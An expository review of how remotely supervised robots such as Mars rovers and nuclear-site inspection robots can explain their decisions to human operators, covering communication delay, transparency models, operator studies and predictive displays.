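# Explaining the behaviour of remote robots to their human operators under communication delay

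## What is a remotely supervised robot, and what counts as explaining it?

A remotely supervised robot does part of its work by itself while a person elsewhere, the operator, sets its goals, checks its progress and steps in when needed. Mars rovers work this way. Undersea vehicles, rescue robots and machines for handling radioactive material also have distant operators, though many of those operators steer far more directly. Operators know the robot only through a communication link, which may be slow, carry little data or be open for only part of the day. Researchers who work on explanation in this setting study what operators need to know about a robot's decisions, how the robot can provide that information, and what happens when an explanation arrives late.

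On 10 December 2025 NASA's Perseverance rover drove 246 metres along the rim of Jezero Crater on Mars. A generative AI system had chosen the waypoints (fixed points at which the rover takes up new instructions) from an orbiter's photographs. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover, had tested the commands on a software replica before sending them. The rover still strayed a little from the planned route, according to Jalopnik's *Mars Rover Can't Escape AI Even On A Whole Separate Planet*, because its own driving software responded to data from the ground around it. NASA later published an image of both routes, using data the rover sent back after the drive to plot the actual one. During the drive, the engineers had only old photographs and a prediction of the rover's route.

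The deviation that day was small, but in the summer of 2023 the same rover drove 759 metres across a boulder field named Snowdrift Peak, where the straight-line route, with two stops for science, was 520 metres. Much of the extra distance came from steering around rocks that were not visible in the orbiter images, according to NASA JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*.

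JPL's drivers, called rover planners, study such drives in a visualisation tool named Caspian. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* says they do this to understand why the rover took one path over the other options.

### Degrees of control

Teleoperation is control in which the operator commands the robot's movements directly. In May 2025 the fire brigade of Limburg-Noord in the Netherlands sent a teleoperated robot into parts of a burning store where hazardous substances kept firefighters out. Verhagen (2026) reports in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* that this was the brigade's first use of the robot. In supervisory control, the robot acts by itself between occasional instructions. Shared control lies between these two, with the robot's movement blending input from the human and the machine. Jetter, Raule and colleagues, in *Mixed-Initiative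 Dynamic Autonomy Through Variable Levels of Immersion and Control (MIDA-VIC)*, distinguish shared control from traded control, in which the operator drives one stretch in detail and hands the next to the robot.

Mars rovers accept commands at several of these levels. In *Surface Navigation and Mobility Intelligence on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, Maimone, Biesiadecki and colleagues describe three layers of driving command for Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004. Jetter and colleagues attribute the same three layers to Curiosity, which landed in 2012. The chapter they cite predates Curiosity's landing, so it is weak evidence for the claim, but accounts of Curiosity support it.

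- Motor commands fix how far each wheel and each steering actuator turns. Drivers of Spirit and Opportunity used them to scuff rocks or to dig a shallow trench with one wheel. Matt Heverly, a planner for Curiosity, gave Gizmodo the example of spinning a motor 100 revolutions.
- Driving primitives are arcs, with straight lines and turns on the spot as special cases. Curiosity's planners specify an arc by its length and its change of heading, and the rover turns its wheels the calculated amount without checking that it has arrived.
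- Path selection leaves the arcs and turns to the rover. The planner names a place to reach.

*Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years*, by Rankin, Maimone and colleagues, lists four grades within Curiosity's path-selection layer. The rover can head straight for the waypoint, head straight for it but halt if its terrain map shows a hazard on the way, steer around only the keep-out zones that humans have marked, or steer around every hazard its cameras detect. In this last mode, called AutoNav, the rover stops every half metre (up to 1.5 metres on safe ground), takes four sets of images, evaluates the hazards and chooses where to drive next, according to NASA JPL's *Surface System Software and Rover Navigation*.

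The motor commands and arcs are in effect teleoperation, with the movements written hours ahead. Path selection is supervisory control. Shared control in the strict sense needs a steady stream of human input, which rules it out on Mars, although "guarded" driving on Spirit and Opportunity came near it because the operator fixed the movement and the onboard software could block it. Curiosity's planners have given the rover little freedom. In its first seven years, only 33.2% of attempted drives included any waypoint driving, and they built the rest entirely from arcs and turns.

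### How late the news arrives

Round-trip delay is the time from sending a command to receiving the first sign of its effect, excluding the robot's own processing time. The speed of light sets the minimum delay, and routing, relays and antenna scheduling add to it. For the Moon, the minimum is about 2.56 seconds, but *Every Move You Make* (Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues, 2026) cites an expected 6 to 10 seconds for NASA's lunar rover VIPER, whose signals pass through the Deep Space Network, the agency's system of large ground antennas.

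Published figures for the minimum communication delay to Mars disagree. *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone, 2007) gives 8 to 42 minutes for a radio round trip, whereas Rankin and colleagues give 8 to 21 minutes each way, which would make the minimum round trip 16 minutes. The shorter minimum fits the orbits better, because at a close approach the planets are some 60 to 75 million kilometres apart, and light covers that distance in three to four minutes each way. In the table below, the minimum for Earth is calculated for a signal to the far side of the globe and back, and the minimum for low orbit is calculated for a craft 400 kilometres overhead.

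| Where the robot is | Floor set by the speed of light | Delay in operation | Source for the operational figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Earth, over ground networks | At most about 0.13 s | 0.1 s to several seconds | Cardinaels and colleagues |
| Low Earth orbit | About 0.003 s | A few hundred milliseconds | Jetter and colleagues |
| Moon | About 2.56 s | 6 to 10 s (expected for VIPER); 5 to 14 s (general range) | Cardinaels and colleagues; Jetter and colleagues |
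| Mars | 8 to 42 min | Hours, with one set of commands per Martian day | Maimone and colleagues |

For rovers on Mars, the schedule of contacts matters more than the signal's travel time. The operators of Spirit and Opportunity sent a sequence of commands in the Martian morning and received images and data at the end of the day, so their questions about one day's drive could not affect what the rover did before the next day.

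The longer the communication delay, the more decisions the robot must make itself. Direct driving has worked on the Moon, where, Biesiadecki and colleagues recount, drivers on Earth steered the Soviet Lunokhod vehicles over more than 40 kilometres in the 1970s. According to Cardinaels and colleagues, direct control becomes fragile at delays of between two and ten seconds, when operators tend to move, stop and wait for the image to update. Maimone and colleagues judged direct teleoperation impossible on Mars because signals took an average of 20 minutes for the round trip, antenna time was limited and science goals were hundreds of metres away. Their rovers had to operate unsupervised for hours at a time, sometimes over ground that no image sent to Earth had shown in useful detail.

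How much a robot decides for itself depends on how much autonomy slows it down, as well as on communication delay. Spirit and Opportunity could cover up to 124 metres an hour on directed drives, but only 6 with both hazard avoidance and camera-based position tracking switched on. Their drivers therefore made the decisions themselves when they could see benign terrain ahead, and handed control to the rover for ground beyond what the images showed.

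Operators have the most reason to ask why a robot acted as it did in those stretches. If a planner orders a wheel to turn 100 times and it does, there is little to explain. If the planner orders the rover to a waypoint and it takes a longer route, the reason lies in images the rover took after the order left Earth. The planner did not see the rock or the rover's decision to go around it, but needs some understanding of both to write the next day's commands.

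### What the operator knows, expects and does

Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, divided situation awareness into three levels in 1995: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. Jetter and colleagues apply these levels to a rover. The operator perceives camera images, speed and battery charge, understands that high wheel slip may indicate soft sand, and projects whether the rover will get stuck if it carries on or whether a battery at 20% will last through the next drive. Delay makes projection harder because even a correct reading describes the past, so the operator must work out the rover's present state before predicting what comes next.

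A mental model is the operator's picture of how the robot works and what it will do, and it lasts longer than awareness of the robot's current situation. Cardinaels and colleagues describe how, without delay, people build this model by pressing a key and watching the result, gradually learning to allow for soft soil or slipping wheels. Delay makes it harder to connect an input with its result, which slows the learning. An operator can also have good awareness but a poor model, or the reverse. A newcomer may know exactly where the rover is but have no idea why it avoids certain rocks, while a veteran with an excellent model may have had no fresh data since yesterday.

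Trust is an attitude towards the robot, while reliance is whether the operator leaves it to act. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how reliable the robot is at the task in hand, and Verhagen warns that too much or too little trust can cause harm. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and see reliance in behaviour, and neither measure is a good substitute for the other. Sojourner, which landed on Mars in 1997, was the first spacecraft with onboard autonomous driving. Biesiadecki and colleagues note that its operators greatly underused this ability, partly because the team was generally cautious. This is evidence of low reliance, but it does not show that the team thought badly of the software. Nobody can repair a rover on Mars, so a careful team might leave even a well-regarded function switched off.

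### Explanation, transparency and prediction

An explanation is information about why the robot did, will do or cannot do something. Transparency is the continuous display of a robot's state, plans and uncertainty, whether or not anyone asks why. A prediction is a statement of what will happen next, with or without a reason.

One of Curiosity's drives shows how transparency, prediction and explanation differ. The rover measures its movement by comparing photographs from before and after each short step, a method that fails on ground with few distinct features. On sol 2434 (a sol is a Martian day), the planners expected many such failures and set the limit at ten. The eleventh stopped the drive 2.82 metres short of the predicted distance, as Rankin and colleagues report. A screen showing the rover's position, the failure count and the limit would have provided transparency. The planners' figure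 for the drive's length was a prediction, which turned out wrong. The explanation is that the drive ended because an eleventh tracking failure, on nearly featureless ground, exceeded the limit of ten. Almost all of that information could also have appeared on the screen. The explanation adds that these readings, out of all those taken that day, caused the stop.

Writers on explainable AI often use "transparency" and "explainability" interchangeably. Verhagen's two-dimensional framework, which he first published with Mark Neerincx and Myrthe Tielman in 2021, defines transparency as disclosing information and explainability as clarifying the information disclosed. The framework relates both terms to interpretability and understandability, and classifies AI systems as incomprehensible, interpretable or understandable. On the plainest reading of these labels, a system that discloses nothing usable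 is incomprehensible, one that discloses without clarifying is interpretable, and one that does both is understandable. A class for clarification without disclosure would be empty, since there would be nothing to clarify.

The scheme is useful for remote robots, but the class a system falls into depends partly on the operator. A replay of recorded drive data may be perfectly interpretable to an experienced rover planner but mean very little to a new one.

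A predictive display helps operators anticipate a robot's movement by computing its likely position from their commands and a model of its motion. Cardinaels and colleagues built three versions for a simulated robot that novices drove under an artificial delay of 2.56 seconds. One marked when commands would take effect, another drew the expected path, and another added a band around the path for the worst likely deviation. None of the three gives reasons for the robot's behaviour, and none may be needed when the robot merely follows its operator's steering. Predictive displays are more limited when the robot chooses for itself, because a line on a map covers only the movement it depicts. An operator who has learned that the rover's position tracking fails on featureless sand can also expect trouble on other such stretches, including those with no predicted path yet.

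"Why" questions usually imply a "rather than". Someone who asks why the rover turned left may mean why it turned left rather than going straight on, or rather than stopping, and the two questions have different answers. Such a question is contrastive, and philosophers call the alternative that the questioner has in mind the "foil". A contrastive explanation gives the difference that led to what happened rather than to the foil. Verhagen counts such explanations among the most common types and considers them useful for making an agent more predictable and its reasoning easier to follow. JPL's description of Caspian has the same form, since it refers to one path over other options.

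For a rover, the deciding difference can be quite definite. The path-selection software on Spirit and Opportunity normally considered 96 candidate paths. Biesiadecki and colleagues describe how it scored each by a weighted sum of safety values for the map cells the path touched, then adjusted the scores in favour of the direct line to the goal and the current steering direction. The rover drove the best path, or ended the drive if even the best fell below a threshold. If the rover turned left, the answer to "Why left rather than straight on?" might be that a rock above the 20-centimetre limit lay ahead and lowered the straight path's score by more than the adjustment for directness raised it. The answer to "Why left rather than stopping?" is that at least one path still scored above the threshold. That answer is true, but it doesn't help an operator who wanted to know about the rock. If the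 scores of the rejected paths were not sent with the day's data, the operator must wait for the next contact to find out more.

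## What do operators need explained?

An operator who finds a rover in an unexpected place may first want to know where it was heading, and then why it turned left, whether it will make the same detour tomorrow, or whether it is waiting for help. Each answer draws on different data, so designers have to decide which questions a robot should answer before they decide what it records and, over a link that carries little data, what it sends back.

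*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) uses an imagined rover that makes the questions easy to compare. The rover patrols a store of low-level radioactive waste in steel drums, takes a radiation reading at each waypoint, keeps a set distance from the drums and avoids high-radiation areas if it can. The answers below about Waypoints C and X follow the paper's, and the rest are further illustrations for the same rover.

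| The operator's question | Example answer |
|---|---|
| What is it doing? | It is driving from Waypoint C to Waypoint D and has taken three of its eight readings. |
| Why did it do that and not something else? (Why go to C instead of B?) | Its sensors detected an obstacle between A and B, and it must not collide with obstacles. |
| What will it do next? | It will take a reading at D, then try to reach B from the other side. |
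| Why can't it do something? (Why can't it go to X?) | Its map puts X closer to a storage drum than the rover may go. |
| How sure is it? | The obstacle appeared in only two of three scans, so it may be a reflection. |
| What does it need from the operator? | It needs someone to look at the picture of the obstacle and confirm that the way to B is blocked. |

The question about Waypoint C is about something the rover has done, so an operator can answer it from a log of the rover's sensor readings and decisions. The question about Waypoint X is about something the rover may never have tried, so the software has to work out what would block the order. Luckcuck and colleagues call the two answers explanations of past action and of future inaction. For a planner who sends one set of commands a day, the answer about Waypoint X can save a day that would otherwise be lost to an order the rover would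 reject.

Operators also ask why a robot isn't doing something. *Explain Yourself* (2018) presents a chat interface for autonomous vehicles. In one exchange, the operator sees on the mission display that a vehicle has gone some time without a GPS fix and asks why it isn't taking one. The answer gives the constraints preventing it.

The same interface shows that "How sure is it?" can refer to the robot, which may be unsure whether it has seen an obstacle, or to the software that explains the robot's behaviour, which may be unsure which of several reasons applied. An operator who asks why the robot did something may get several possible reasons, each with a confidence level. If the operator asks again later in the mission, when more information is available, the interface may give a single reason with higher confidence.

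A slightly different list comes from the ORCA Hub, a publicly funded British project to develop robots that inspect and repair offshore energy platforms for operators elsewhere. In *The ORCA Hub*, Hastie, Lohan and colleagues (2018) planned for the questions "Why did you do that?", "What are you doing?", "What do you see/sense?" and "What if you do this instead?", and the instruction "Do this now". Asking what the robot senses lets an operator check the evidence behind its other answers. Answering the "what if" question requires forecasting the outcome of the operator's alternative plan, which neither a record of past decisions nor a display of the current plan can provide. The list doesn't include certainty, but Hastie and colleagues raise it as an open problem because some users want to hear every hypothesis and others only what is certain.

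### The agent transparency model

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, divides the information an interface should give about a robot or other software agent into three levels. It adapts them from Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which describe what the operator knows rather than what the interface shows.

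- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. It answers "What is it doing?" and gives the plan behind "What will it do next?"
- Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning and the constraints it took into account. It answers "Why did it do that?" and "Why can't it do this?"
- Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, including likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty in those forecasts. It answers "How sure is it?" and gives the expected result of whatever the agent does next.

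Answering a question about the future can therefore require information from two levels. The waste-store rover's intention to drive to Waypoint D is level 1 information, and a forecast that it will arrive with enough charge to return is level 3.

None of the levels is specifically for what the robot needs from the operator. The closest is in the report's example of a robot called the Autonomous Squad Member, which would accompany soldiers on foot. If it has to cross an area and lacks data on where the terrain would protect it from enemy fire, it should notify the operator. Chen and colleagues place this notice under level 2, as part of the robot's account of its reasoning. But a notice of missing data is not a request, and an operator who reads one may still have to work out whether the robot has stopped to wait for an answer.

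Chen and colleagues' "agent transparency" is also broader than a running display of state, plans and uncertainty, because level 2 displays reasons before anyone asks. They cite Kilgore and Voshell's proposal to draw each unmanned vehicle on a map as an icon whose size shows how soon it can reach the target and whose opacity shows how well its equipment suits the job. An operator who wonders why the software chose a distant vehicle over the nearest one can see that the nearest has a large, faint icon, meaning that it would arrive first but without the right equipment. Kilgore and Voshell also suggested a fuel display of small blocks, with a red line at the level where the vehicle must refuel. If a new plan would take the fuel below the line, the blocks beyond it turn red, which shows the operator why the plan won't work.

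In Endsley's model, each level of awareness builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues do not require levels of transparency to build on each other in this way, and they suggest that in an emergency an operator may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. A rover planner who has hours to write the next commands also has time to study the reasons for the action.

A robot's confidence is harder to convey than its actions. A rise in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but expressed as odds, from 19 to 1 up to 99 to 1, it looks like a fivefold improvement. Chen and colleagues reviewed experiments on such effects and found no agreed best format. They suggested replacing single probabilities with ranges or graphics, and giving special training to anyone who must interpret extreme values. For military missions, they advised showing the chance of success instead of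 the chance of failure, because people take greater risks when a choice is framed as a loss. That advice has a drawback, since the same review reports that people already tend to underweight possible bad outcomes.

One experiment in the review is relevant to delayed information. Rovira and colleagues coloured information green, yellow or red according to its reliability, which fell with age and in poor sensing conditions. When the task was demanding, performance dropped less among people whose decision aid included the colours than among people whose aid did not. The participants used a scheduling display, so the result is only suggestive for operators reading day-old data from a rover.

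The 2014 report presents a design framework based on earlier theory and experiments. It does not test whether operators want or use all three levels. In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) reviewed projects that had applied the model and judged it still effective for shared understanding and well-calibrated trust. Jessie Chen and Julia Wright helped write both the report and the review, so the review is not independent.

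### Where the evidence of need comes from

Few researchers have asked working operators of remote robots what they want explained. Most of what is known comes from operators' mistakes, from engineers and managers, or from members of the public.

Operators' mistakes are the most direct evidence that they need explanations. *Explanation Capabilities for Behavior-Based Robot Control*, a January 2012 Tech Briefs summary of work by Terrance Huntsberger at JPL, describes an earlier study of people working with an autonomous vehicle at a distance. The study examined "grounding", the process by which partners in a conversation make sure they understand each other. Because they lacked context, people were unsure how to interpret the data the vehicle had collected, and they then made errors in the commands they gave it. They made more errors as they activated more of the vehicle's autonomous capabilities.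 One of the study's conclusions was that such a vehicle should be able to describe which action it chose and why.

This supports the case for explanation, but only weakly, because the summary doesn't include the number of people or errors. More autonomy may also have made the commands more complicated, in which case some of the extra errors would have occurred even with perfect explanations.

In *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots*, Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie (2020) point out that a remote robot usually appears to its operator as a moving dot on a screen. The dot doesn't show what the robot can do, whereas someone standing beside it could see whether it had an arm or a camera. No single robot can yet do every job in an offshore emergency, so one operator may have to manage a ground robot that inspects the area, a heavier one that puts out the fire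 and a drone that photographs the damage. The operator needs to know what each can't do, for example that a robot with a low battery or no camera can't inspect an area.

That is a position paper, and the ORCA Hub's list of questions likewise came from its researchers at the start of the project. Hastie and colleagues planned to study operators' goals, mental models and terminology later, in the operators' workplace.

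In November 2023 a team at the Colorado School of Mines interviewed five space-robotics professionals, each from a different company, for 30 to 60 minutes about how much autonomy space robots should have. *Robot, Take the Joystick*, by Smith, Mott and Williams, reports that most of the five had moved from engineering into management and that one had worked as a spacecraft operator. The sample questions in the paper don't mention explanation. The researchers themselves recommended designing explainable systems, based on what the five said about trust.

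Several remarks do point to information operators would need. One interviewee wanted a person to check that what a satellite senses matches what the team can verify on the ground. Interviewees also wanted systems that alert an operator to an unexpected failure and let the operator take over. But taking over can be dangerous. One company let people abort an operation to increase their trust in the system, although aborting at the wrong moment could put the whole operation at greater risk. Another interviewee said designers have to consider whether human intervention would leave the system unable to continue by itself.

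An operator with an abort button therefore needs to know what will happen if they step in now, a question that lists of "why" questions leave out. The ORCA Hub's "What if you do this instead?" comes closest. With a communication delay, the answer also has to be correct for the moment the command reaches the robot.

Luckcuck and colleagues describe a study in which 16 people with a stake in nuclear robotics read scenarios and said what information they would want. The researchers then compared the replies with the way people explain things to each other (Taylor, Jay and colleagues, 2022, *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?*). Scenarios let people ask for information that no existing robot offers. Luckcuck and colleagues also discuss two small studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which researchers built a system first and then asked users which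 of its explanations they preferred. Participants often favoured explanations that mentioned the robot's goal, but in the larger study those explanations were also longer and more detailed, which may have been why people liked them.

Emergency responders may put other needs ahead of explanations. During a field exercise described in *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022), researchers worked with KHG, a German organisation that responds to nuclear accidents. KHG considered it essential that robots run reliably on request and around the clock, and its staff preferred simple, modular machines that are easy to learn. They were wary of autonomous functions and new interfaces that nobody had systematically evaluated. An explainer is a new interface, so such users would need to see it evaluated before they trusted it.

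By far the largest collection of questions comes from people who have never supervised a remote robot as a job. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 people online and showed them short videos of household robots at work and written scenarios, including some in which a robot lists the chores it did while its owner was out. For each scenario, participants wrote four questions they would want the robot to answer and rated how important each answer was to them. They did not control the robots, and there was no communication delay. But an owner who comes home to a list of finished chores is in much the same position as a planner reading a rover's daily report.

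Only 190 of the 1,893 usable questions were "why" questions. More than a fifth were about details of what the robot had done, such as which objects it had used, and about an eighth were about what it was able to do. Participants rated "why" questions at 3.58 out of 5 for importance, the second-lowest score among the 12 categories. They gave the highest rating, 4.01, to questions about potential problems, such as what would happen if the robot dropped a piece of clothing or how it would detect its own mistakes.

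The gap between those scores is modest, and participants rated only questions they had thought of themselves. But the preference for questions about potential problems makes sense for remote robots too. An operator who will be out of contact for several hours cannot help if a wheel starts to slip, so they have good reason to ask beforehand what the rover would do.

### Operators, engineers, inspectors and novices

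People in different roles can ask the same question for different purposes. Luckcuck and colleagues imagine a nuclear inspector asking the waste-store rover why it can't go to Waypoint X. The inspector already knows X is too close to a drum and wants to confirm the rover would refuse for the right reason. An operator who asks the same question probably wants a reading from that spot. The inspector only needs to know that the rover must keep its distance, but the operator would also benefit from knowing the nearest place it may stop.

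Engineers need more detail about the robot's internals than operators do, because they may have to repair or change its software. An engineer might want to know which sensor reading triggered which rule, while an operator deciding on the next command may need to know only what the obstacle is and where it is. Existing methods for answering "why" and "why not" questions often grew out of debugging tools, and Luckcuck and colleagues warn that the resulting explanations may suit software developers better than other people. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues point out that a robot's designer knows the most about how it works but seldom talks to the operator, who has to infer how it works from the robot and its interface.

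In the household study, people who described themselves as new to robots devoted more of their questions to what the robot had done and to the state of the home. Those with more experience asked more often how the robot made decisions and how it would deal with difficult situations. "Experienced" is relative here, since only four of the 100 participants had ever programmed a robot. One space professional interviewed by Smith and colleagues did not trust operators' decisions until the operators had developed a feel for how things move in space, which suggests that new operators may also need explanations of the environment.

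An engineer may need as much help as a novice in interpreting a figure such as "87% confident". *The Who in Explainable AI* (2021) compared how people with and without a background in AI perceived three kinds of AI-generated explanation. Both groups placed unwarranted faith in numbers, and those with the AI background were more inclined to over-trust them.

What an operator needs explained can depend as much on time pressure as on role. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that a robot should explain itself in less detail during an emergency, so that the operator doesn't lose time they could use to avert the danger. The same person might need a one-line answer while a robot is heading for a drum, and the full record the next morning.

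### What regulators and standards ask for

Regulators usually need to reconstruct a decision after the operator can no longer act on it. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report for the US Department of Energy about nuclear power plants, separates this need from the operator's. Operators must be able to understand and predict what automation does, while licence holders and regulators must be able to trace its behaviour if it fails. A complete log might therefore meet an investigator's needs but be no use to an operator who has a minute to decide.

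Representatives of the Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's civil nuclear regulator, helped write a set of principles for autonomous robots in hazardous environments. Luckcuck and colleagues report that the principles call for autonomous components to be "as transparent and verifiable as possible" and for systems to be "demonstrably trustworthy" to their operators. They also cite a standard on the ethical design of robots, which treats the loss of human trust as a hazard and suggests explanations as one way to restore it.

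Phrases like these set an aim without specifying how a developer would show that a particular robot meets it. Luckcuck and colleagues propose one way to gather such evidence before anyone installs the software on a real machine. A tester would run the software in a simulated store and ask about each safety rule in turn, as the inspector does with Waypoint X, checking that it refuses the forbidden order and gives the correct reason. They had designed this system but not yet built it.

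## What does communication delay do to an explanation?

By the time an operator reads why a robot turned left, the robot has moved on, and the operator's response will reach it later still. How much later depends on the round-trip delay, R, and on r, the time the operator takes to read the screen, decide what to do and send a command.

Suppose a picture takes d₁ seconds to travel from the robot to the operator, the operator takes r seconds to decide, and the command takes d₂ seconds to travel back. The robot changes what it is doing d₁ + r + d₂ seconds after the picture was taken. If R = d₁ + d₂ is the round-trip delay, the total is R + r, regardless of how the delay is split between the two directions.

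If signals take 10 seconds for a round trip and the operator takes 8 seconds to decide, the rover receives a command 18 seconds after sending the picture it is based on. At 0.5 metres per second, it travels 9 metres in that time. If the delay is the same in both directions, the rover travels 2.5 metres before the picture reaches the operator, 4 metres while the operator decides, and 2.5 metres while the command is on its way.

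A warning about a rock therefore gives the operator time to stop the rover only if the rock is more than 9 metres, plus the braking distance, beyond the pictured position. If the rover's cameras can't identify rocks more than 5 metres away, no explanation of the hazard will arrive in time at that speed. The rover has to slow to about 0.28 metres per second (5 metres divided by 18 seconds) or stop without waiting for the operator.

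An explanation can change r, the time the operator takes to decide. If the reasons take five extra seconds to read, the rover travels another 2.5 metres. A clear explanation might instead save time if the operator would otherwise have to work out the reason from the pictures. On Earth, r often matters far more than the link delay. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, the round-trip delay is 0.3 seconds, and the remote operator needs 8 seconds to decide. The car covers 83 metres before the command takes effect, and only 3 of those metres are due to the delay.

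### The cost of a follow-up question

Each question the operator asks before sending a command adds another R + r to the delay before the robot's behaviour changes. In the example above, if the operator asks one question first, the command takes effect 36 seconds after the moment shown in the first picture, when the rover has travelled 18 metres. If the operator asks two questions, one after the other, the rover travels 27 metres. In general, a command sent after n questions takes effect after (n + 1)(R + r), assuming that the robot answers at once and the operator needs the same time at each step.

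The waste-store rover from the previous section shows how delay affects a conversation. An operator who sees it heading for Waypoint C asks why it isn't going to B, and learns that there is an obstacle. The operator then asks how certain that is. By the time the answer arrives, the rover may already be on its way to D, and would have to drive back to check the obstacle again. The operator could have stopped the rover before asking anything, but that delays the task, and some robots can't safely stop halfway through one.

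The robot can avoid the extra round trips by sending answers to likely follow-up questions along with its first explanation. It can also send enough of its decision records for an explainer on the operator's side to answer those questions. Both methods use more of the link's capacity, and neither helps with a question that needs a new measurement. The same round-trip delays apply when the robot asks the operator for help.

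### Explaining before and after the drive

The planners for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity sent one set of commands a day, which made R + r about one Martian day. A warning that a rover issued at noon would have reached them after the drive was over. The signal's travel time alone would have left an operator some room to step in, because at their most cautious pace of 6 metres an hour, the rovers would have moved only 2 metres during a 20-minute round trip.

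This leaves two times when an explanation can affect what a rover does. Before sending the plan, the planner can ask how the rover would respond to a rock on the route, or which of its limits might end the drive early. After the results come back, the planner can ask why the rover stopped short or took a longer route, and use the answer in the next plan.

Simulation is one way to get answers before the drive. O'Keefe, McCutchan and colleagues (2025), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, tested whether practice on a digital twin, a virtual copy of a robot and its surroundings, helped 24 people drive a physical rover and use its arm to deploy radio antennas. The group that first did a practice run on the twin finished the task in 28% less time and made 85% fewer unrecoverable errors than the group that drove the real rover straight away. The experiment had no communication delay, and the second group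 had no practice at all, so the benefit may not be specific to digital twins. Participants also controlled the rover directly, so they learned how it handles, which is only part of what a planner needs to know about a rover that chooses its own route.

*Emerging Autonomy Solutions for Human and Robotic Deep Space Exploration*, by Luebbers, Chang and colleagues (2021), considers a harder case, a rover on Jupiter's moon Europa. Signals would take hours to make the round trip, and each exchange would also drain a battery that the rover could not recharge. The rover would therefore have to choose some of its own goals. The paper argues that operators would need to understand how it makes decisions to trust it with a high-level plan and to respond quickly to a failure.

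Engineers could run the rover's software in a simulated Europa beforehand to see how it would behave in particular situations. If the planned route later proved impossible, the rover could send a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have to be different for the result to change. For example, an operator who learned that a slope was three degrees too steep could look for a gentler one without having to send a question and wait for the reply. Luebbers and colleagues proposed this approach but did not test it on operators.

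### Moving and waiting

People who control a robot directly usually find their own way of coping with a delay. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) had people operate a mechanical arm that copied their movements after a pause. Most of them spontaneously began to make one movement, wait to see the result, and then make the next. This "move-and-wait" strategy worked, and Ferrell could use measurements made without a delay to predict accurately how long a task would take with one.

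A task takes roughly T₀ + NR, where T₀ is the time without delay, N is the number of times the operator stops to wait, and R is the delay. Twenty waits add about 51 seconds at a lunar delay of 2.56 seconds, and 200 seconds at a delay of 10 seconds. An operator can save time by making fewer, longer movements, but then has to predict the result of each one further ahead.

Waiting also makes the picture accurate again. Once the robot has stopped and its last images have arrived, the screen shows the robot's real position, and the operator can read an explanation without the robot moving any further. But Cardinaels and colleagues point out that if other vehicles or people move during the delay, the view is out of date however long the operator waits.

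*Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* reports an experiment for remote surgery in which participants adopted the same waiting strategy once the delay exceeded about 1.5 seconds. Waiting kept their movements accurate but made the task take longer. When they had to keep up a steady pace, their accuracy fell sharply and some couldn't finish within the 90-second limit. An operator who has to keep moving has little time to read reasons, so an explanation is easier to use during a stop.

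Even a lunar delay can slow work considerably. *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* (2017) compared a 2.6-second video delay, which matches that of an operator on Earth driving a robot on the far side of the Moon, with the delay of 0.4 seconds or less that astronauts on a nearby space station would have. Exploration took two and a half times as long with the longer delay.

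### Showing the path or the timing

The experiment by Cardinaels and colleagues tested which of three kinds of predictive display helps drivers most under a fixed delay of 2.56 seconds. The 24 novices used the arrow keys to steer a simulated robot across lunar terrain. Each drove once with delayed video alone and once with each display added, in an order that varied between participants.

- The Network display had a timeline for each arrow key. When the driver pressed a key, a green block appeared at one end and slid to the other in 2.56 seconds, arriving when the effect of the command became visible in the video.
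- The Path display drew three lines on the ground ahead of the robot, one for each wheel and one for the centre. The software calculated them from the keys the driver had pressed, as if the ground were perfect.
- The Envelope display added a shaded cone around the centre line. Its edges marked the furthest the robot could stray because of slipping wheels, slopes, uneven motors and other modelled disturbances.

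The Path display predicted the robot's path by adding up the movements from commands that had not yet taken effect. If the left and right wheels move at speeds v_L and v_R and are a distance d apart, the robot moves forward at (v_L + v_R)/2 and turns at a rate of (v_R − v_L)/d. The Envelope display used the same equations with the worst wheel speeds that the modelled disturbances could produce.

Participants could practise for up to 90 seconds before each drive, then had 300 seconds to reach a target that was out of sight at the start. The researchers counted every gap of at least 2.56 seconds between key presses as a move-and-wait pause. Participants also rated the mental demand of each drive from 0 to 20.

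| Display | Mean completion time | Drives that ran out of time (of 24) | Median number of pauses | Mean mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed video only | 198.5 s | 2 | 5 | 13.2 |
| Network | 204.2 s | 4 | 8.5 | 12.1 |
| Path | 138.3 s | 0 | 1 | 7.3 |
| Envelope | 184.8 s | 2 | 1 | 9.3 |

Path was significantly faster than each of the other three, which did not differ reliably from one another. It also produced significantly fewer pauses than video alone or Network. The Envelope display's median number of pauses was just as low, but participants varied so much that its advantage may be due to chance. Path and Envelope reduced mental demand compared with video alone, and Path reduced it most.

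Cardinaels and colleagues conclude that Path helped because it reduced move-and-wait behaviour, but judging by their figures, this seems to be only part of the reason. With video alone, participants made an average of about eight long pauses, typically a little over three seconds each, or roughly 25 seconds in total. Path shortened the average drive by 60 seconds, so most of the saving must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from fewer wrong turns to correct or fewer of the shorter hesitations that the researchers didn't count.

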